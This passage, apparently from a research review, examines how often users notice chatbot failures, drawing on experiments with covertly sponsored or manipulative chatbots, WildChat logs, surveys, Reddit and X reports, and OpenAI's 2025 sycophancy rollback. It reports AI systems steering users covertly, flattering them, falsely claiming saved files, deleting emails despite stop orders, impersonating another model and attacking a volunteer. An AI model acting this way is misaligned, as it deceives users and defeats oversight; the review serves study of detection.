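People who did notice the promotion were usually right about its target. But at the rates in the second and third rows, about 90% of reports would be false alarms if only one conversation in 20 involved active promotion.

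The labels and warning raised the share of participants who reported bias to only 39.9%. Some participants may have seen the labels without considering the chatbot's advice biased.

The way the models persuaded shoppers helps to explain why so few people noticed. The models praised sponsored books, but the strongest predictors that a shopper would choose one were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. A shopper who reads a lukewarm description can't know that the same model would have been enthusiastic if the book had been sponsored. A shopper who relied on two of the clues from RogueAI, short answers and hedging, would have suspected the wrong books, because the model wrote longer descriptions of the books it was promoting and hedged about the rest.

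No book cost more than $10, and people might be more careful with a bigger purchase. The situation is realistic, though. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. An advert beside an answer doesn't mean the answer is slanted, but the same paper cites tests of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it.

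### Manipulative and slanted advice

How many people notice also depends on how the researchers ask. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, counted how many of their 233 participants mentioned hidden motives unprompted in their feedback. Participants discussed imaginary financial or emotional problems with a neutral chatbot, one with a hidden harmful aim, or one with both a hidden harmful aim and a list of psychological tactics to use.

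| Chatbot | Mentioned ulterior motives, financial problems | Mentioned ulterior motives, emotional problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Both manipulative chatbots moved people towards a harmful option in about 60% of financial decisions and 42% of emotional ones. The tactics therefore added little to the harm, although they may have made the manipulation easier to notice in financial conversations. Each group had only about 39 people, so the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% is about six people. In the emotional conversations, the differences between the three chatbots could easily be due to chance.

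Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and questions that participants might really ask a chatbot. They instructed it to steer participants towards a harmful belief, for example by nudging them towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. The 250 people who got no warning moved an average of 15 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale. They still rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7. They rated the bias in its advice at 4.30, slightly above the midpoint, so some probably sensed a slant without seeing it as a sign of bad faith.

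Smith and colleagues made the chatbot subtler because people in a preliminary study often saw through the first version. Detection rates in such experiments therefore depend partly on how obvious the researchers make the deception.

Even careful readers disagree about which replies are manipulative. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies for manipulative tactics and hidden aims, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.35 and 0.49. A model judge hardly agreed with them, with a kappa of at most 0.11. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found that, in conversations with 1,035 people, scores from four existing methods for measuring manipulation or persuasion didn't track how far participants' beliefs moved, so an automated detector can miss plain sentences that change someone's mind while flagging manipulative phrases that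 have no effect.

Noticing that a chatbot is biased may not protect people from its influence. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar political topics and a city budget with a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had a hidden liberal or conservative bias. People who talked to a biased chatbot tended to move towards its position, even when it ran against their own party, and those who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the people who noticed the bias may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

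People who notice manipulation may also say nothing about it to the chatbot. Smith and colleagues gave another 238 participants a display that pointed out the manipulation as it happened, and these participants challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. Researchers who search chat logs for accusations will therefore undercount suspicious users.

### Deception that nobody asked for

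In all these experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbot to deceive or steer people, so they knew what it was trying to do. A dishonest company could give a chatbot similar instructions. The experiments are less like deception that arises in training or use, as when a model learns to flatter users because raters reward agreement. Nobody writes down such an aim, so researchers would first have to establish that it exists, using the kind of evidence that Shi and colleagues require for strategic deception. Without that evidence, they can't sort conversations into deceptive and honest ones to calculate a hit rate.

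The closest evidence comes from the disputed training experiment by Wen and colleagues, who never told their models to mislead anyone. People accepted wrong answers from the models, but whether those answers were deceptive depends on whether deception requires intent.

Deception that arises in training could be harder to notice than deception a model is instructed to carry out. An instruction to be evasive can leave traces like those in RogueAI, whereas training on human approval tends to remove whatever raters notice and dislike. But a habit learned in training may appear in many conversations, and someone who can compare them may find a pattern that no single user could see. Salvi and colleagues found the lukewarm descriptions by comparing how the models described sponsored and other books across all the transcripts. Each shopper had only one conversation and didn't know which books were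 sponsored.

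## How often do users notice failures in everyday use?

Experiments measure how well people detect a fault that a researcher has planted or asks about, while logs of ordinary conversations show how often people react to faults when nobody has asked them to judge anything. WildChat, the largest public collection of such logs, comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their conversations be published anonymously.

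Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined a random sample of 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations. These date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof counted false answers as failures, and also answers that missed what the user wanted. They found a failure in 62,557 conversations (63%) and sorted these by the user's reaction:

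| Type of failure | User's reaction | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Visible | Corrected the model, complained or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | Reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible | None | 49,368 | 79% |

Potts and Sudhof warn that monitoring based on user complaints would catch only 12% of failures. The figure could be as high as 21% if it included the mixed conversations, since users also reacted to something in those.

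### Failures that drew no reaction

In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the user stops writing with the problem still unsolved. In a "silent mismatch", the model gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and neither the user nor the model points this out. In a "confidence trap", the model states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it, sometimes building on it in later messages. Each of these three patterns was more common than visible failure, and a conversation could contain more than one of them.

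Unacknowledged contradictions were much rarer, but they tended to occur in the same conversations as confidence traps. When the two occurred together, the model confidently told the user one thing and then the opposite. Other conversations drifted away from the user's goal, got stuck in a loop, or only partly recovered from a mistake. Just ten conversations fitted none of the patterns.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check the model's work more easily and are more willing to object. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, where writers can't run a test to find out that the model has misunderstood the request.

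### How far to trust the labels

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned these labels in two steps. First, it and two other models separately tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. Opus then read a summary of all three models' tags, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and of what kind. When GPT-5.4 repeated the second step using the same kind of summary, the two models agreed 94% of the time on whether there had been a failure, with a kappa of 0.84.

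That agreement offers limited reassurance, because any mistake in the summary would have affected both models' judgements in the same way. When the two models read the conversations directly, kappa fell to 0.62. It fell from 0.92 to 0.51 for confidence traps and from 0.81 to 0.16, not far above chance, for walkaways. The models also agreed only moderately (0.49) in the first step on whether a reply contained a factual error.

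Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations while developing the categories, and they supervised the models that refined the instructions. But they don't report how often people would agree with the final labels. They point out that a person can need to do extensive research to check a single conversation, and that the labelling models are far more capable than the ones that wrote the replies. These points make the labels plausible but don't show how accurate they are.

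The labelling model's instructions defined an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or didn't react to, so even perfect labels would include failures that users noticed but didn't mention.

In WildChat, 63% of the sampled conversations contain only one message from the user, so those users had no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no recorded reaction. The 79% is therefore the share of failures with no recorded reaction, and the share that users failed to notice could be much lower. It is probably still substantial, since even warned readers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment missed two thirds of slight falsehoods. The logs can't show how many failures users missed. Potts and Sudhof also didn't count how often users rejected sound replies, so there is no false alarm rate.

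To see whether the results apply to newer models, Potts and Sudhof had four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the new ones, which is evidence that newer models fail less often on such requests. The vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies, so it isn't evidence about what users notice.

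The 41.7% also fits poorly with the 63% for the whole sample. If 41.7% of all single-message conversations failed, about 98% of the longer ones would have to have failed. The overall failure rate is therefore much less certain than the exact counts make it seem.

### Why practised users have more visible failures

In April 2026, Potts and Sudhof followed this up by asking how users' skill with AI affects what happens when a model fails. *A paradox of AI fluency* draws on 1,000 conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. The main analysis covers the 20,969 left after they removed two large groups of near-identical conversations. A model rated the user's fluency in each conversation on four levels, from minimal to high.

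| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average complexity of the task (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |

The most fluent users worked through several versions of an answer with the model, questioned its output and adjusted their goals as they went. The model classified 93% of their conversations as collaborative in this sense, compared with under 1% of conversations at the lowest fluency level. Passively accepting the first answer was the strongest sign of low fluency.

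Fluent users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. After adjusting for task complexity, conversation length and the number of fluent behaviours, each step up in fluency was associated with about 12% higher odds of a failure-free conversation. It was also associated with roughly double the odds that a failure, if one occurred, would be visible. Harder tasks made failures less visible. Fluent users were also more likely to recover partially from a mistake, getting some of what they wanted.

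The remaining 19% of practised users' failures were mixed, so about 26% of their conversations contained at least one problem that drew no reaction, compared with about 21% for the least fluent users. Practised users objected to many more failures, but they also encountered more.

The link between fluency and visible failure is partly a result of the method. Different models judged fluency and labelled the failures, but both sets of labels came from the same conversations, and a user who pushes back will tend to score higher on both. Failures may also make users look more fluent, because someone who gets a good answer at once has nothing to refine or correct. To separate fluency from failure, researchers would have to measure users' skill before the conversation begins.

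### What users remember and complain about

Surveys can reveal faults that users noticed but never mentioned to the chatbot. In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States about "deceptive" answers, meaning any false, inaccurate or misleading information, intentional or not. The most common kinds were oversimplified answers, which 54% of participants had encountered, and outdated information, which 42% had. About half had received such answers when asking about research.

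Zhan and colleagues surveyed only people who had already noticed a deceptive answer from ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the results how many users notice such answers or how often they occur. Of the participants, 41% said they rarely received deceptive information, 52% said sometimes, and 7% said very frequently. But only 9% always checked ChatGPT's answers, while 44% did so occasionally. People who rarely check may report few false answers because they believed the others. Oversimplified answers may be prominent in the survey for a similar reason, since a reader can see that an answer lacks detail without knowing the subject.

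After noticing a false answer, 54% of people kept using ChatGPT as much as before, 39% used it less, and 7% stopped. A company that tracked only the customers who left would have missed most of the people who noticed false answers. In interviews with twelve participants, some said they had become more cautious, while others said they had come to trust ChatGPT more as they found it useful.

People who complain in public choose what to mention. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025. A model extracted the problems people described and sorted them into seven categories from a US government framework for managing AI risks. Some problems, such as outages, concerned the service rather than a reply.

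| Category | Examples of what it covers | Share of 32,302 mentions |
|---|---|---:|
| Validity and reliability | False facts, inconsistent quality | 58% |
| Accountability and transparency; security and resilience | Lack of information about the system; disrupted service | 26% |
| Safety | Dangerous advice, encouragement of harmful behaviour | 6% |
| Fairness | Stereotypes, unfair advantages for students who cheat | 5% |
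| Privacy | Use or retention of personal data | 4% |
| Explainability | Answers with no clear reasoning behind them | 1% |

Some of the complaints in the smaller categories describe faults that a fact-checker would miss. A user with ADHD observed that when they told chatbots they couldn't do something, the models "never questioned the fundamental premise" and only suggested ways around it. Another user noticed that ChatGPT had recommended turning off a browser security feature across a whole website without mentioning the danger. That user knew enough about web security to object, but a beginner might have followed the advice.

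Li and colleagues coded 200 entries by hand to check the model's sorting, and the model chose the same category 87% of the time. It therefore sorted the complaints fairly well, but nobody checked whether the complaints were true. The shares also describe what people discuss on Reddit, and the sample favoured the highest-ranked posts. Fairness may get fewer mentions than false facts because unfair answers are rarer, or because one person can't see how the chatbot would have answered somebody else. Complaints that a model has got worse are also hard to assess because users are comparing its current answers with their memory of earlier ones.

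### Reports of deceptive and disobedient AI

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected users' reports of more serious misconduct from the social network X. It covered scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer, and related behaviour such as open disobedience. The researchers gathered 3.39 million posts from between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI together with a problem or a strong reaction and contained an image or a link to a conversation. One model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

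In one case, a coding assistant twice confirmed that it had saved a user's files when it hadn't, and the user lost the data. In another, an agent (a model that can take actions as well as write replies) deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. A user asked an agent running on a model called Kimi to start Claude Opus, but the agent failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

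Shaffer Shane and colleagues relied mainly on the model's score to verify the reports. The score reflected whether the screenshot looked credible and whether an ordinary error was a more likely explanation. The researchers looked into the background of some cases but didn't routinely contact the people who had posted them. They acknowledge that screenshots can be fake and that some incidents may be malfunctions. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility, and only 30 scored 7 or more.

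Users' evidence of intent was often weak. Several reports include a confession the model made when the user confronted it, for example that it had invented test results "to sound authoritative", but a sycophantic model may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. The evidence was better for the one incident that scored 8, in which an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer documented the attack, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which hadn't called for anything like it.

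To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, and Opus agreed with their combined score at 0.77. This is a reasonable result, though an average of two people's scores is less noisy than either person's alone. A test of 52 posts is also too small to detect a low false alarm rate, which matters because genuine cases are so rare. If Opus wrongly passed only one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, those errors would account for about half of the 895.

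Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of possible reports rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that models may have become more prone to scheming, but also that more people may have been using agents or posting good evidence. Reports have continued to increase. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the same British research centre, recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Software developers reported most of the year's incidents.

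### Faults that leave no complaint

Public reports overrepresent faults that are easy to notice. Suppose that agents delete files against instructions in 1,000 conversations and chatbots invent citations in another 1,000. If users notice 90% of the deletions and 10% of the invented citations, and one in ten of those who notice posts about it, there will be 90 reports of deletions and 10 of invented citations. Judging by the posts, deletions would seem nine times as common. Collections based on press reports, such as the one described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, also leave out faults that no journalist found newsworthy.

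Successful deceptions are the most likely to be missing from users' posts, because a user who doesn't notice a deception has no reason to report it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model whose written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its answer, and they suggest that users may find this too subtle to notice.

Testers and companies can find some of these cases by reading logs, without waiting for a user to complain. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, drawn from METR's own tests and from companies' disclosures. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR can't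 rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

Chat logs include faults that the user missed, but not what the user thought or did after closing the chat. Surveys can cover this, but people can report only the faults they noticed and still remember. Researchers could measure noticing more directly by asking users about a conversation soon after it ended and having someone else check the replies, including those the user thought were fine.

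## When users say a model has got worse, has it?

Users have complained that almost every widely used model has got worse, according to Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Two waves of these complaints in autumn 2026 included little evidence.

The technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether they felt that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Walker (2026) reported the result on 3 November in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*. Of more than 1,200 voters, over 60% said it had got worse, just under 20% said it hadn't, 14.6% were unsure, and 5.6% didn't use Gemini. These shares account for the whole vote, so there was apparently no separate option for people who thought Gemini had improved. Readers chose whether to vote, and those with a grievance had more reason to. The only other evidence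 was readers' comments. One reader estimated that replies had become less comprehensive "by a factor of about five", but Walker gives no old and new replies to compare.

In September, within days of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, praise for the model gave way to complaints that it had become less intelligent, according to *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Users writing in Chinese complained most, and many claimed that OpenAI was sending their questions to a weaker model. Some said that an app update helped a little. The article quotes no statement from OpenAI about the cause.

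These users tested the model by asking it for random numbers and pasting the answers into a web page, which guessed which model had produced them. This can work in principle, because models favour some numbers over others. The test could support the claim about weaker models, though it doesn't measure the quality of replies. But nobody knows how often the page would mistake the real Astra for another model.

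### Four explanations for one complaint

The system may have changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services that ten companies run to give programmers access to models. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities used to choose it. Over more than four months, 29 of the services showed 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that define them. A company can change how it runs such a model without changing the model itself. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two companies declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly. A shift in probabilities doesn't show whether the replies got worse. Establishing that requires the kind of statistical test described earlier.

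Companies also change how they run their own models. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol to save computing power within days of its general release in July 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026). There is no sign that this made replies worse. Such changes sometimes do make replies worse, as users of Claude Code correctly suspected in spring 2026. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that an OpenAI manager also acknowledged two bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 in the company's coding tool for about two days.

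Users may think a model has got worse because their standards have risen. When people complained that GPT-4 had got worse, the programmer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and they were seeing more of its flaws.

Or the user's tasks may have become harder. Someone who gets good short emails from a chatbot may next ask it for a contract, or start a project that runs to dozens of messages. Even if the questions get no harder, a longer conversation can make an unchanged model less accurate, as it did in Şenol's dialogues.

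Chance alone will also produce some complaints. Suppose a model fails 10% of requests at random and each user makes 20 requests a week. About 4% of users will have five or more failures in a given week, at least two and a half times the average. Among a million users, that is about 43,000 people each week, even though the model has not changed. If a few hundred of them post about it, they will find each other's posts and take them as confirmation that the model has got worse.

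### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

By July 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had declined, and OpenAI had denied degrading it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, could test for a change because OpenAI still offered programmers two dated versions, from March and June. They put the same questions to both. The results for GPT-4, from a revised version of the paper, went in both directions:

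| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correctly said whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answered opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered questions that required several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answered US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

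Random variation can't explain differences of this size. When the researchers ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion poll, 3% to 7% of its answers changed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

GPT-4's fall from 52% to 10% for code came from formatting, so it doesn't show that the model had become less able. The June version put marks around its code so that it would display neatly in a chat window, and the testing website rejected anything that wasn't pure code. With the marks removed, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March version 26.

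The first version of the paper reported only the drop in code that ran as delivered. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that readers had confused behaviour with capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Companies often adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, a relatively cheap round of extra training that can bring out or suppress a capability.

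Their main example was the test on prime numbers. The first version of the paper had used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that a change in the default guess had looked like a collapse in ability.

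A result in the revised paper complicates this conclusion. Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version still scored 84%. The two teams probably got different results because they chose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than four fifths of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could spot at least some of these (it rejected 16,450 for being even), so it could do the easy part of the task. The June version called almost every number composite.

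Even this wasn't clearly a loss of ability. The prompt told the model to think step by step, and the June version didn't follow that instruction. The average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, about the length of "[No]". Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three quarters of the gap depended on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said it took slightly different prompts to bring out the capability.

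This doesn't help people whose old prompts have stopped working. In the Scientific American article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra says that when a behaviour users have come to trust changes without their knowledge, the applications they have built on it start to misbehave. One of the paper's tests asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 did so 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. Most readers would never notice, but a program that looks for "[yes]" would fail. A user who complained in June 2023 that GPT-4 no longer did what they asked could well have been right, but this was poor evidence that the model had become less intelligent.

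### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The 2023 comparison shows that a model can change after people start using it, but not whether users would have complained if it had stayed the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better answer, a tie, or both being bad. The website reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't affect it.

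The study covers May 2023 to August 2024 and uses only votes in which both models were frozen. Each model was either a dated version that its company had promised not to change or a model with published weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. The analysis compares earlier and later verdicts on the same pair, so the arrival of better models on the website can't distort the result.

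Overall, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and the share for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each year, 2023 and 2024. The share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. A company that tracked such ratings for one of these models would have thought that its product was getting worse.

To interpret the rise, Chen, Zheng and Zhu use a simple model of how people vote. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has an acceptance threshold, r, which is the lowest quality they will accept. They vote "both are bad" if

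max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise prefer the answer that seems better. Suppose a voter rates two answers 5 and 6 out of 10. With a threshold of 4, the second answer wins. If the threshold rises to 7, both are bad. Both are also bad if the threshold stays at 4 but the voter reads more closely, finds more flaws, and now rates the answers 2 and 3. The third possibility is that the answers really are worse, for example because the prompt was harder. The study calls voters pickier in the first two cases, in which only the voter has changed.

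In all three cases the second answer is still the better one, so the ranking of the models needn't change. It didn't change in 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes. The stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that chose a winner) stayed at about two thirds, with a trend of 0.00 points a month, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share should have fallen towards half if voters had become careless, or if only the stronger model in a pair had got worse. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when that share fell by as much as 9.4 points, but there were few votes and few models that year.

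### Is it the voters or something else?

A stable ranking doesn't rule out a cause that lowers the quality of both answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore repeated the analysis in many ways, adjusting for possible causes or leaving out the votes they could have affected:

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month, in points |
|---|---:|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
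| Easy English prompts with a single message | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods when the voting page didn't change | 1.03 |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 1.10 |
| The same voter at different times | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair at different times | 2.30 |

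There is a rise in every row, so no single alternative explanation the researchers could measure accounts for all of it. But its size is uncertain, because the website's operators released only labels for the prompts behind these votes, such as whether a prompt involved code or required problem-solving, and not the text. A language model assigned the difficulty labels, and they can't show whether the coding questions became harder. The labels and details such as prompt length together explain only about 2% of the variation in verdicts on a given pair. Under one standard assumption about unrecorded features, the rise would still be about one point a month if a complete description of the prompts explained 10% of the variation, and would vanish if it explained 23%.

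The models may not have stayed entirely unchanged either. A company can add a new system prompt or a length limit to a fixed version, which would usually change how much the model writes. Only eight of the 40 models checked passed a strict test for stable answer length. The rise was smaller among those eight and largest among models with published weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found nearly all its suspected changes in that last group. These groups cover different models and months, so the comparison is only suggestive, but changes in how companies ran the models may have added to the trend.

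On 7 August 2024, in the last week of the data, daily traffic rose by almost a third and the share of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points. Slowly rising standards can't easily explain such a sudden jump, so an influx of different visitors or prompts is a more likely cause. Without that week, the trend is still 1.56 points a month, so most of it doesn't depend on the jump.

The best evidence that people themselves became harsher is in the last two rows of the table, because a change in who was voting can't explain a rise within the same voter. However, the "voter" in these data is a code derived from a network address. An office or a household may share one address, and one person may use several. The comparison on the same pair also uses only 11,642 votes.

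Newcomers were harsher too, and their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. They had no earlier recorded votes on the website, so they may have formed higher standards by using better chatbots elsewhere. They may also have been more demanding people to begin with than those who came early. The study didn't record what other chatbots people used, but it found that meeting a stronger model in one comparison didn't make a voter's next verdict harsher, so if better models do raise people's standards, they probably do it gradually.

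### Correcting for a moving standard

Frozen models can also serve as a reference for measuring how much verdicts have shifted in general. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did this with the 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. For each model, they used only the pairs that didn't include it to estimate how verdicts changed from month to month, then subtracted that change from the verdicts on the pairs that did.

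Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rises by seven points in five months, or 1.4 points a month. If the share rises by six points on the other frozen pairs, the correction leaves a rise of only one point, or 0.2 a month. The actual averages were close to this, at 1.40 points a month before the correction and 0.19 after it. The rise was statistically significant for 17 of the 18 models before the correction, but for only three afterwards.

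The correction removes any trend the models share, whatever its cause. It would remove the effect of harder prompts for every model as well as the effect of rising standards, so the drop to 0.19 shows that the models shared a trend, but not that voters caused it. This hardly matters to a company that wants to know whether its own product has declined. If people reject the product more often while results for the frozen references hold steady, it probably has. But the company might not want to remove all of the drift, because if people now need more from a chatbot, their dissatisfaction is useful information even when the product hasn't changed.

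The votes also can't show whether voters have raised their threshold or are reading more closely, and the difference affects how far to trust complaints. In signal detection terms, a voter with a higher threshold has moved their criterion and rejects answers they would once have accepted. A voter who reads more closely may have gained sensitivity and be catching real errors they used to miss. That voter would be right about the faults they found, even though the model had not got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest using answers with known flaws to tell the two apart. Arena has no answer key, so its votes can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

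The votes are also more than two years old, and they come from people who chose to compare models. Standards may have risen faster since then or levelled off. If they still rose at 1.71 points a month, the share of rejected answers would grow by about 0.4 points in a week, too little for any user to notice. A gradual rise in standards is therefore a poor explanation for the complaints about GPT-6 Astra, which began within days of its release. Overloaded servers, a switch to weaker models, chance, or fading initial enthusiasm would fit the timing better.

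Over six months, the same rate would add about ten points, enough to explain some of the discontent with Gemini even if Google had changed nothing. Google could find out by having people rate replies from the current Gemini and an older frozen version in the same weeks, without telling them which was which.

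## When have impressions caught what tests missed?

In three cases, OpenAI or Anthropic has published a detailed explanation of a fault that people sensed while the company's own tests looked normal. The companies had access to records that no outsider could check, but they were describing their own mistakes and motives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, and OpenAI updated it several times under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before each release. Automated "offline evaluations" scored a new version on maths, coding, chat and personality, and other tests covered safety. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Experienced staff also did "vibe checks", which involved spending time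 talking to the model.

An early sign that ChatGPT had changed came from users, outside these checks. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The people who wrote were delighted and weren't reporting a fault.

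In April, OpenAI narrowed the candidates for the next update to a handful with the best test scores. One of them, which staff called HH, did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return every day, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off.

Accounts differ on how precisely the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and that it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, though, people at the company had identified the specific problem as well as sensing that something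 was off.

It isn't surprising that testers would talk about tone. Excessive praise in a single reply looks much like warmth, and someone chatting with a model for an afternoon won't repeat each question from the opposite point of view to test for sycophancy.

OpenAI chose good numbers over the testers' unease and began the release on Thursday 24 April, finishing the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, the feedback had convinced OpenAI that the users were right. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

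### Why the numbers looked good

None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B test probably made matters worse. It counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training reward, so it couldn't independently check the training. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. If people approve of flattery, as experiments suggest they often do, a flattering model earns more reward in training and then scores better in the test.

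Users noticed when the model became more sycophantic, but their complaints were weaker evidence of how sycophantic it had been before. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding, and much of the earlier sycophancy remained after the rollback.

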